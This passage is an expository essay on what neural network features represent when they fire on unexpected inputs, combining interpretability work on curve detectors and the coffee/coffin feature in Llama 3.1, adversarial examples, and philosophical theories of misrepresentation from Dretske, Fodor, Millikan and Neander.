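# What neural network features represent when they fire on the wrong inputs

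## What does it mean to say that a feature in a neural network represents a concept?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the label "dog" or a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the details of those steps by adjusting them on many examples until the outputs are mostly right, so building a network does not tell people what its inner parts do. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and they often report that some part of a network represents a concept, such as a neuron that represents dog heads or a pattern of activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

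Most of the evidence that a feature represents a concept is that it becomes active when the concept is present in the input. But the same feature often also becomes active on inputs where no person would find the concept, and people can construct such inputs deliberately. It is not obvious what the feature represents then, or whether it represents anything. The question belongs to both computer science and the philosophy of mind, where people have argued since the 1980s over what makes a physical state be about something and how such a state can be wrong.

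### Neurons, activations and directions

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes it as two operations: a weighted sum of its inputs, then a fixed function of that sum. In many image networks, the function turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is large. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input (for an image, the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel), each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the network's output. Training compares this output with the correct answer and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

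A layer of n neurons produces n activations for each input. The list of these activations, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), is a point in an n-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is another list of n numbers, v = (v₁, …, vₙ), and the activity along it is v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ. A single neuron corresponds to a direction where one entry of v is 1 and the others are 0.

Researchers care about the general case because concepts often don't line up with single neurons. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that most of the information about meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) recounts the best-known example, which uses the lists of numbers that networks learn for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list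 for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

### How a feature gets its label

A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers treat as standing for something. To label one, they usually collect the inputs that activate it most, name what those inputs have in common, then interfere with the feature and check that the network's behaviour changes in a way that fits the name.

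In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used seven tests to check, with unusual care, whether a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, represents curves. The photographs that made these neurons fire strongly contained curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, at a different orientation for each neuron, and those that produced a moderate response contained less perfect curves. When the team used an optimiser to alter an image to raise a neuron's activation, curves appeared. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves drawn at many angles. When they rotated photographs, one neuron's activation fell as that of the next in the family rose. The weights leading into the neurons could be read as a procedure for assembling a curve from shorter pieces, and the later neurons that used their output detected shapes such as circles and spirals. When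 the team set the weights by hand to follow this procedure, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They still allowed that something other than a curve might activate the neurons, but only rarely or weakly.

Nobody can spend that effort on every feature of a large model. For image networks, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) offers a systematic procedure, network dissection, which matches units to visual concepts and then tests the units by switching them on and off. For language models, researchers mostly use another language model to name the features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) worked with Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. They used about 32,000 features from each of its 32 layers, extracted with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The labelling model reads passages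 on which a feature fires and writes a description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the feature will fire on new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. As Ronge and colleagues point out, a label of this kind is based entirely on when the feature fires. Researchers have to test the feature's effect on the model's output separately.

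Some features do well on this test. One feature in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on "coffee" and "espresso", though not on "portafilter" or "ristretto". It also fired on German and Japanese translations of the same passage, and its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences that Ronge and colleagues had graded from irrelevant to directly about coffee. The base model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when the experimenters turned the feature up, it continued with coffee. When they turned the feature down, a sentence about a Brazilian crop at a Swedish breakfast no longer mentioned coffee.

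These two kinds of evidence have become something like an official definition of representation. Freiesleben holds that a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a structure in activation space "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to," a concept. It defines a concept loosely, as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and allows for concepts that have no natural description in human language.

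Neither definition settles how to describe cases where part of a network fires on something that isn't an instance of the concept. Freiesleben's condition on activation covers only instances of the concept. A part can be predictive of dogs, in the sense Barez and colleagues need, and still occasionally fire on a cat.

### Two uses of "feature"

The word "feature" causes some of the confusion, because researchers use it both for something inside the network and for the thing outside that the network responds to, sometimes within a page or two. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. Olah and colleagues write that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", which puts features inside the network. In the same article they describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs.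 Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for things outside the network. They imagine an image classifier in which each neuron responds only to one "specific visual feature", such as the colour red. Yet they also write that curve detectors, which are neurons, recur across vision models "and so are a feature".

Philosophers usually distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers because it separates the question of which contents a model has learned to represent from the question of which of its parts carry them.

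The distinction between vehicle and content matters even more when a feature fires on unexpected inputs. If "feature" means the property in the image, then "the feature was active but no such feature was there" is a contradiction. Once we separate vehicle from content, we can say without contradiction that the vehicle was active and the thing in its label was absent. Recent technical usage leans towards the vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features (single neurons, directions, the units of a sparse autoencoder, and nodes in a circuit), and all four are internal parts on which an experimenter can intervene. On that usage, the thing outside the network is better called a property or a concept.

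### Two uses of "representation"

"Representation" also has two meanings. In machine learning it can mean any intermediate pattern of activity. The glossary of Olah and colleagues defines a representation as the space formed by the activations of all the neurons in a layer, so every neural network has representations in this sense. These representations can't be mistaken, because the definition doesn't tie them to particular things in the world.

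Philosophers require a representation to do more than carry information. For Williams and colleagues, a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Smoke carries information about fire, but *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) observes that it does not represent fire in any meaningful way, apparently because it plays no role within a larger system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires that an internal state carry information about what it represents, that the system use it, and that the state be able to misrepresent its object.

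The curve detectors do well on the first two criteria, since they fire on curves and later neurons use their output to build circles. Misrepresentation is harder to establish, because some fact has to make firing on a non-curve a mistake, and a record of what the neuron fires on does not obviously contain such a fact. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers don't need one as long as they use the word "representation" to describe, compare and manipulate internal states, but that stronger conclusions about what a model represents do require one. Freiesleben says he means representation only in the sense that the letter m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, and he makes no claim about anything like a mental state. A researcher can therefore say that a neuron represents dogs without taking a position on whether it can misrepresent them, but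 calling a particular firing an error assumes that it can.

### Adversarial examples

The most striking unexpected firings come from inputs designed to cause them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images that differ very slightly from an ordinary photograph but that a network misclassifies. In the best-known case, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, adding a faint overlay of what looks like static to a photograph of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon.

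The formal definition, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give it, has two parts. Let x be an input whose correct class is c\*, and let f(x) be the class to which the network gives the highest probability. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ c\*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is a small limit the experimenter picks in advance. Size is often measured as the largest change to any single colour value in the image, with ε = 8/255, so that no value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255.

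Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the network's error rises as input number i increases. For small changes δᵢ, the total rise in error is roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The attacker maximises this sum by setting every δᵢ to +ε or −ε, whichever matches the sign of gᵢ. The rise is then roughly ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so the total can be large even when each gᵢ is tiny. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this method, called the fast gradient sign method, which was used in the panda attack. The problem has persisted. One standard classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined was right on 94.78% of ordinary test images and on 0% after a standard set of attacks altered them.

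The panda case is interesting because people still see a panda, but the formula doesn't include human perception. It limits ‖δ‖ as a substitute, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that none of the usual measures of size is a perfect model of human perception. At 8/255 the substitute is decent but imperfect. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that, on one perceptual measure, such changes were about as noticeable as the harmless edit of cropping two pixels off an image and resizing it. On a minority of images, a person could spot the changes on close inspection.

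Two kinds of input are related to adversarial examples but fall outside the definition. The first is the adversarial patch, a small region, like a sticker, that the attacker can change without limit while leaving the rest of the picture alone. The second is an image that is nonsense throughout. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to "cat" with more than 90% confidence, but the results still look like noise to a person. Many such images exist. In a space of 3,072 input numbers, the images that the network confidently assigned to a class varied along roughly 3,060 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class.

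All of these definitions concern the network's final output, but an attacker can use the same procedure to target a single feature inside the network. The optimiser that Olah and colleagues used to find curves also altered an image to raise an activation.

### Coffee and coffins

A feature can fire on an unexpected input even when no attacker is involved. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 that was automatically labeled "references to coffee" but fires on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". They gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, and the unaltered model continued by writing about a coffin. With the feature turned far down, the model still referred to the coffin but avoided that word and used others such as "casket".

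There are four ways to read what happened when the feature fired on "coffin".

- The firing is an error. The feature means coffee, and the network has gone into a state that stands for coffee when there is no coffee in the text. This is misrepresentation in the philosophers' sense.
- The firing is correct and the label is too narrow. The feature's content is something wider, such as "coffee or coffin", and the input satisfies it. A concept that any of several kinds of thing can satisfy is a disjunctive concept. (The philosophers' stock case is a state that horses set off and that a cow on a dark night sets off too.)
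- The firing is a by-product of storage. Networks can hold more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition, so activity that belongs to one feature shows up faintly in others. The activity on "coffin" would then stand for nothing, much as a stranger's voice leaking onto a telephone line is no part of the call.
- The fault lies in the method that found the feature. The sparse autoencoder may have lumped together activity that the network keeps apart, or the labelling model may have worked from too few passages. Somebody has made a mistake here, but it is the researchers.

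These four explanations call for different repairs. An error is a reason to retrain the network, a disjunctive content is a reason to rewrite the label, and a bad method is a reason to find a better one. Leakage may need no repair if the later layers filter it out. A rise in the feature's activation on the word "coffin" is compatible with all four. Ronge and colleagues report that the feature responds to the fragment "coff" wherever it occurs, but they leave open whether features like this one fail to match their labels because several concepts have run together in one feature, because the automatic description is wrong, or because the steering failed.

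## Why can correlation not tell a mistaken firing from a broader concept?

Anyone who calls the coffee feature's firing on "coffin" an error has to show that the feature means "coffee" and not "coffee or coffin". The natural way to find out what a feature means is to check what it fires on. This feature fires on both words, so the wider label fits its behaviour better, and under that label the firing isn't an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. They encountered it while testing a theory of mental content that closely resembles how researchers now label features.

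### Content as information

The theory starts from the idea that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern version to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe. The rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age because each year of growth normally adds a ring, and a thought might similarly be about dogs because dogs normally cause it.

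Fred Dretske made the idea precise in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1  and  P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

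Dretske demanded certainty partly because of how probabilities combine. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the demand was a mistake, but not one that defeats the general plan. Demanding certainty also rules out false information. Dretske accepted that, and compared misinformation to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so he needed something more than information to explain them.

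### Fodor's argument

In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) argued that Dretske and Stampe, the Wisconsin philosophers of the title, had not found a way to tell error from a broader meaning. The obvious proposal is that a state means its usual cause, and an occurrence with some other cause, which Fodor calls "wild", is false. The following version of his objection replaces his letters with the stock example of the horse and the cow.

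1. Assume that a state represents whatever it correlates with best.
2. Horses usually cause state R. One dark night a cow causes it, and we want to call this an error.
3. If the cow caused R, then cows on dark nights are also enough to bring R about.
4. So R correlates better with "horse or cow on a dark night" than with "horse" alone.
5. By step 1, R represents "horse or cow on a dark night".
6. The animal outside is a horse or a cow on a dark night, so R is correct, and we were wrong to call it an error.
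7. The same reasoning works for any other cause of R, so R is never in error.

The argument depends on step 1, which Fodor describes as a sort of principle of charity built into causal theories. He also gives evidence that Dretske accepts it. On a planet with two liquids that look alike, H₂O and another called XYZ, a person might learn the word "water" from samples of only one. Dretske holds that this person's concept covers both liquids, because the other would have triggered it too. So a state's content depends on what would trigger it as well as what actually did.

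Many things can make a person think of a dog when no dog is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists foxes seen at odd angles, LSD, electrodes in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Someone who thinks of a dog on hearing that question has not made a mistake. Partly for this reason, the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* warn against treating the disjunction problem and the problem of false belief as the same problem. The warning also applies to language models, where a dog feature could properly fire on a question about Fido. That firing would be neither an error nor a reason to relabel the feature "dog or question about Fido".

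### A worked example

In an invented set of 1,000 images, 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show other things. A feature fires on 95 of the horses, 18 of the night cows and nothing else. Which label fits the feature better, "horse" or "horse or cow at night"?

A standard measure of fit is mutual information, the average amount, in bits, that knowing one thing tells you about another. Let X record whether the feature fires and Y whether the label applies. Then

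I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of firing or silence with label or no label. The fraction inside the logarithm compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if firing and label had nothing to do with each other. If they really had nothing to do with each other, every fraction would be 1, every logarithm 0, and the total 0.

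Here the feature fires on 113 images, so p(fires) = 0.113. The label "horse" applies to 100 images, so p(horse) = 0.1. Both occur on 95 images, so the term for this combination is 0.095 × log₂[0.095 / (0.113 × 0.1)], or about 0.292. The other terms are calculated the same way.

| Combination | "Horse" | "Horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, label applies | 95 images: 0.292 | 113 images: 0.346 |
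| Fires, label does not apply | 18 images: −0.045 | 0 images: 0 |
| Silent, label applies | 5 images: −0.021 | 7 images: −0.027 |
| Silent, label does not apply | 882 images: 0.127 | 880 images: 0.152 |
| Mutual information | about 0.35 bits | about 0.47 bits |

The wider label, "horse or cow at night", has the higher correlation. Under that label, the feature has never fired wrongly and has missed 7 animals, whereas under "horse" it has fired wrongly 18 times and missed 5 horses. Each firing that counts as an error under a label lowers that label's correlation, so choosing labels by correlation favors those under which the network appears to make fewer mistakes.

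Dretske would not have used mutual information, because it is an average over many signals and he held that the content of a particular signal cannot be averaged. By his own definition, a signal carries the information that there is a horse only if the probability of a horse, given the signal, is 1. If we treat the frequencies in the set as probabilities, then when the feature fires, the probability of a horse is 95/113, or 84%, and the probability of a horse or a night cow is 1. So the firing carries the information that there is a horse or a night cow, but not that there is a horse.

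Correlation can favour a broader label over "horse" even when the errors are rare. If the feature had fired on only 2 of the 20 night cows, "horse" would score about 0.41 bits and "horse or cow at night" about 0.37. But a label that added only those two cows to "horse", under a description that fits no others, such as "cow on a moonless night, facing left", would score about 0.43. Adding images on which the feature fires always raises the score of a label that already correlates with the feature, because the label then applies more often when the feature is active and just as often as before when it is silent.

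Horses on which the feature does not fire raise the opposite problem. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, notes alongside the disjunction problem that not all cats cause the state that is supposed to mean "cat". If we choose labels by correlation, we can remove such misses by narrowing the label to exclude them. If we keep widening the label to cover wrong firings and narrowing it to exclude misses, the label in the original example becomes "one of the 113 images on which this feature fires". It scores about 0.51 bits, the most that any label could. This label fits perfectly and rules out error, but only because it repeats the record of firings.

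Automatic labelling has the same weakness. If a feature fires on both "coffee" and "coffin", a description that covers both words should score higher on the correlation measure Ronge and colleagues used than one that covers only "coffee", even if the firing on "coffin" is a mistake.

### Dretske's learning period

To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state acquires its content during learning and keeps it afterward. To teach a child the concept of a bird, a teacher shows the child birds and other things, with feedback, until some state in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, the state means that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", that state has occurred without a bird, and the child has a false belief. Dretske compares this with a map, on which blue ink means water because mapmakers use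 it to record water. The ink still means water even if a careless mapmaker puts it where there is dry land.

Fodor calls this move "ingenious but hopeless". Some of his complaints are fairly minor. He objects that learning doesn't stop at a definite moment, and that the account covers only learned states, so an animal's innate information could never be false.

His main objection is that the repair fails even when the teaching goes perfectly. Suppose the pupil sees horses throughout training and learns to produce R for all of them and for nothing else. After training, the pupil sees a cow at night and produces R. The same cow would presumably have set off R during training too. If we count what would have happened during training as well as what did, training linked R to "horse or cow at night", so the later firing is correct.

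Dretske can't easily refuse to count what would have happened, because he relies on it himself. All water contains oxygen, so he has to explain why a child has learned the concept of water and not the concept of containing oxygen. His answer is that if we tested the child on rust or air, which also contain oxygen, the child would not respond. But if not responding to rust counts against "contains oxygen", then responding to an airplane should count in favour of "bird or airplane".

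Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the cow but not a response to a horse. Fodor agrees that this would separate the two cases, but he thinks neither he nor Dretske can accept it, because the teacher's intention to reward only responses to horses would then fix the content, instead of a correlation. They were trying to explain how a physical state comes to be about something without assuming a mind whose states are already about things. Fodor published his own solution in 1987, based on the idea that cows can trigger the state only because horses do, while horses would trigger it even if cows did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution has won general agreement.

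### What changes when the training set is fixed

Fodor's minor complaints have little force against a neural network, because its features come from training, and engineers can record which images they trained it on and the exact step at which they stopped adjusting the weights.

The problem remains if we count only the training images. Suppose they included no cows at night. "Horse" and "horse or cow at night" then apply to exactly the same images, so the narrow label is no longer worse than the broad one, but their mutual information with the feature is identical. Correlation therefore gives no reason to prefer "horse", even though the feature learned only from horses. We can also easily check whether the feature would have fired on a night cow during training. The finished network is the network as it stood at the last training step, so if it fires on a night cow now, it would have fired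 on one then.

The appeal to correction is more attractive than it was for Dretske, because the teacher is now an arithmetical procedure with no intentions of its own. If someone had included a night cow labeled "cow" in the training data and the network had output "horse", the next update would have shifted the weights. But people wrote the labels, so the standard of correctness still depends on their view of what counts as a horse. The update also corrects the network's final output, not the feature. If other features had outweighed this one and the network had output "cow" with high confidence, the update would have left the feature almost unchanged. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a text, with no horse label at all. Theories that appeal to function try to derive a standard of correctness from a training process without relying on people's standards.

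### The problem reaches interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a LessWrong dialogue between two speakers called John and Steve, applies the problem to interpretability. John thinks interpretability researchers and philosophers are asking basically the same question, one group about activations and the other about atoms, and that both first tried to answer it in terms of causes and information. Steve adds the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to an impersonator. We want to call the response to the impersonator a mistake, but under a theory based on mutual information, the neuron means "Halle Berry or Halle Berry impersonator".

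The dialogue's new claim is that researchers could find the right feature and misinterpret it. Suppose that a network contains a direction that stands for horses, and that the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse. The direction still has only one meaning, but a researcher who collects the inputs that activate it will find horses, some cows and perhaps other things, and may well conclude that it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. A researcher who searches for the direction that best matches photographs of horses could therefore pass over the one the network uses and choose another that happens to track horses more accurately than the network does.

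This is a thought experiment, and John says it is probably an oversimplification. The dialogue gives no measured case of a feature that looks polysemantic for this reason. John's remark that current methods are "mostly correlative" is fair about how researchers label features. It is less fair about experiments that turn features up or down, which give evidence about how later layers use a feature. Steve also doubts that an ordinary classifier makes errors by its own standard, because when it calls a raccoon a cat, it falls short of a standard that people brought to it. A language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting its text very well.

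In a 2026 ICML paper, Landau and Keren apply Fodor's argument to comparisons between whole networks. They use it against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models are coming to represent things in the same way because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from a measure called kernel alignment. For every pair of inputs, researchers compute how similar the activations are in one network, do the same in another network, and check whether the two sets of similarities agree. Huh and colleagues found that agreement rises as models get larger and better, even between models trained on different kinds of data.

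Landau and Keren object that such agreement between networks cannot determine what their features represent. If two networks both place images of cows at night close to images of horses, their alignment on these images could be perfect whether both mistake cows for horses or both have the concept "horse or cow at night". Finding the same pattern in a second network might make it less likely that the pattern is an accident of how one network stores information, but this additional correlation is still compatible with both error and a broader concept.

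The agreement may also be weaker than it looks. Landau and Keren cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible chance correlations grows as models get larger. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, leaving a more modest similarity in local structure. The objection from content would still apply even if every alignment had survived the correction.

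## What could make a feature's firing a mistake?

Correlation alone can't show that a firing is a mistake, as *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) also points out, so some further fact must make it one. Fodor looked for that fact in how a state's causes depend on one another. Most later philosophers have looked in the history that gave the state its job, and some people who discuss interpretability look at what happens after the state occurs. We can test all of these ideas on an image classifier's horse feature, which fires on horses and also on cows at night. We'll assume that the classifier's training images included horses and cows by day, but no cows at night.

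### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

A cow on a dark night makes someone think of a horse only because it looks like one. Fodor's solution of 1987 builds on this one-sided dependence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state R means "horse" if

1. it is a law that horses cause R;
2. anything else that causes R does so only because horses do, while horses would cause R even if the other things did not; and
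3. this dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a fact about how R came about.

Fodor needs condition 3 because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. The dogs learned to salivate at the bell only because food already made them salivate, but salivating is not a thought about food.

If the horse feature meets these conditions, it means "horse", and its firing on a cow at night is a mistake. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we have to ask whether the actual laws show this dependence, and that imagining a thinker who meets the conditions isn't enough. The dependence is hard to check in a brain, but in a network an experimenter can change any weight and see which inputs stop making the feature fire.

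Suppose, to invent a very small example, that the horse feature is a single neuron with activation

max(0, 2s + 2m − 2p − 1),

where s, m and p are the activations of earlier neurons that respond to a large four-legged outline, a mane and a patched coat. A horse gives s = m = 1 and p = 0, so the activation is 3. A cow by day gives s = p = 1 and m = 0, so the neuron stays silent. At night the patches don't show, p drops to 0, and the activation is 1.

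Whether night cows trigger this neuron only because horses do depends on how we stop horses from triggering it. If we change the weight on the mane from 2 to −1, horses no longer activate the neuron but night cows still do, which suggests that the two responses are independent. But that change is rather contrived. A common way to interpret "if horses had no effect" is to consider the smallest change that would make it true. If we measure size by the sum of the squared changes, the smallest change that silences the neuron for horses lowers the weights on the outline and the mane from 2 to 1 and raises the threshold (the 1 that the formula subtracts) to 2. This also silences it for night cows. The smallest change that silences it for night cows lowers the weight on the outline to 1.5 and raises the threshold to 1.5, and horses still produce an activation of 2. On this measure, the response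 to night cows depends on the response to horses but not the reverse, which is the asymmetry Fodor wants.

Unfortunately, the test gives this result because horses activate the neuron more strongly than night cows do. An optimiser could build an image that activates it more strongly still, with s = m = 3 and an activation of 11. The smallest change that stops the neuron firing for this image also stops it firing for horses, but the smallest change that stops it firing for horses leaves the image with an activation of 4. By the same test, horses trigger the neuron only because the artificial image does, so the neuron means the artificial image. Fodor could exclude the image by arguing that no law of nature concerns such things, but it's doubtful that any law concerns cows at night either.

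Other objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy apply to networks almost unchanged. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa observed in 1994 that a well-placed microelectrode could produce nearly any brain state, whether or not horses could. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent whenever they turn a feature up by hand, as in the experiments with the coffee feature, so almost no feature would meet condition 2. We could avoid this by counting only causes that arrive through the network's input, but horses affect the feature only through patterns of pixels. If horses triggered the feature through only one pattern, disabling that pattern's effect would also disable the effect of horses, whereas the pattern would still trigger the feature if horses changed their looks. The feature would therefore mean the pattern. In reality many patterns trigger it, and there may be no single cause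 on which all the others depend, in which case the feature has no meaning under the theory.

Critics have also asked what could produce the dependence. It would be circular to answer that people associate cows with horses and horses with R because R means "horse". A better answer, for a network, is that training raised the weight on the outline because horses have that outline, and the same weight now makes the feature fire on night cows. This seems to be the real sense in which the night cow's effect depends on the horse's, but condition 3 rules it out because it is a fact about the past.

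Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory of 1999 is a simpler causal theory that avoids many of these counterfactual questions. On this theory, a basic term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members trigger it most reliably. In the invented set of 1,000 images, the horse feature fired on 95 of 100 horses and 18 of 20 night cows. If the set also contained 80 cows by day, the feature fired on only 18% of all cows, so it means "horse". "Cow at night" isn't a candidate because it isn't a natural kind. But if all the cows had appeared at night and the feature had fired on all 20, it would have meant "cow", even though its response to horses was the same.

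### Error as malfunction

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, which depends mainly on its history. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why creatures with hearts survived. A heart that has stopped still has this function, so it can fail to perform it. In the same way, a state with the function of representing horses can fail by occurring when there is no horse.

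Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this to neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain. These neurons carry information about edges, and evolution kept them for that reason. If one fires where there is no edge, or stays silent where there is one, it misrepresents. "Supposed to" needn't refer to anyone's wishes here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), defenders of these theories treat functions as descriptive facts, and most hold that a thing's function is what things of its type were selected to do.

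On any theory of this kind, the horse feature's firing is a mistake when the thing it has the function of representing is absent. The theories differ, often a lot, on what that thing is.

Their favourite example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things in its pond are flies, so snapping usually gets it food. If someone flicks a dark pellet past the frog and it snaps, has its visual system made a mistake?

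Ruth Millikan determines what the signal means by looking at the system that uses it. That system darts out the tongue, and its function is to get food into the frog. When it helped the frog's ancestors survive, it did so because the signal coincided with food. So the signal means "frog food", and firing at the pellet is an error. Karen Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. A frog's visual system has no sensitivity to nutrition, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. It favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so firing at the pellet is correct. Neander's account still allows for errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small, dark things.

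Nicholas Agar combines the two contents into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers something like "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties occur together. The four accounts differ about the pellet, even though the frog's behaviour and evolutionary history are the same in each.

### The same theories applied to the horse feature

On Millikan's account, the horse feature's meaning depends on what the later layers need from it. Their function during training was to give the right label a high probability. When the feature helped by raising the probability of "horse", it did so because the image showed a horse. So the feature means "horse", and its firing on a night cow is a mistake, as the interpretability researcher's label suggests. The meaning is less clear if the later layers also use the feature to recognise carts or saddles, since the condition they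 need may then be something like "horse or riding equipment".

Neander's theory gives a different result. The earlier layers respond to visible things such as outlines and manes. They can't detect whether an animal is biologically a horse, so training can't have favoured a response to that. In the small example, the content would be something like "a large four-legged outline with no visible patches", which the night cow satisfies. The feature would be mistaken if it fired on random static, which has no such outline. Neander adds a condition that rules out a pattern of pixels as the content, because the system responds to the outline by responding to the pixels, and not the other way round.

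Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how odd the results of Millikan's theory can be. A mutation gives the kimu a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that a place is free of snorf, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would willingly walk into a group of them to see a red flag.

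Networks can easily end up like the kimu. If every horse in the training set stands beside a white fence, a neuron may learn to respond to the fence, and training will keep it because fences go with the label "horse". On Millikan's theory, the neuron's firing means "horse" and is a mistake whenever there is a fence but no horse, whereas on Neander's it means "white fence" and is correct in those cases. An engineer looking for the shortcut would learn more from Neander's label, even though it implies that the neuron made no mistake.

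In later work, Dretske tried to avoid choosing between contents like these by requiring learning. He was worried by certain ocean bacteria that die in the presence of oxygen and contain tiny magnets, which guide them along the earth's magnetic field down into oxygen-free mud. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upward to their death. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate safe mud, but they have worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature can represent the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it, so that no fixed list of nearby signs could be the content instead. By 1988 he seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still thought learning was necessary for a content to explain behaviour.

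The 1986 proposal strangely implies that a network can't misrepresent horses once its training ends, unless its past ability to learn is enough. During training, new images can add new routes to the horse feature. Once engineers freeze the weights, the list of pixel patterns that trigger the feature is long but finite, and it never changes. Dretske's 1981 account had the opposite result, because it held that errors only began when learning ended.

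His 1988 account fits training better. Early in training, some neuron fires slightly more often for horses than for other things, so training strengthens its connection to the output "horse". From then on, the neuron has the function of indicating horses. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that the learning period only works in a system that already has a suitable functional layout, so it can't explain how representation begins. In an artificial network, engineers designed that layout, which explains its origin but makes it harder to claim that the resulting standard doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

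Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics", from his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, suits networks in several respects. Shea looks for an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under varied conditions. Some process must have stabilised that outcome, such as natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival, although he also allows functions that come from design. The system must also produce the outcome using internal parts that stand in useful relations to the world. A trained classifier plausibly meets these conditions. It labels very different photographs of horses correctly, feedback stabilised that success, and the horse feature's correlation with horses helps to explain it. Shea's theory also doesn't require us to divide the network neatly into a part that produces the feature and a part that uses it,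 as Millikan's does.

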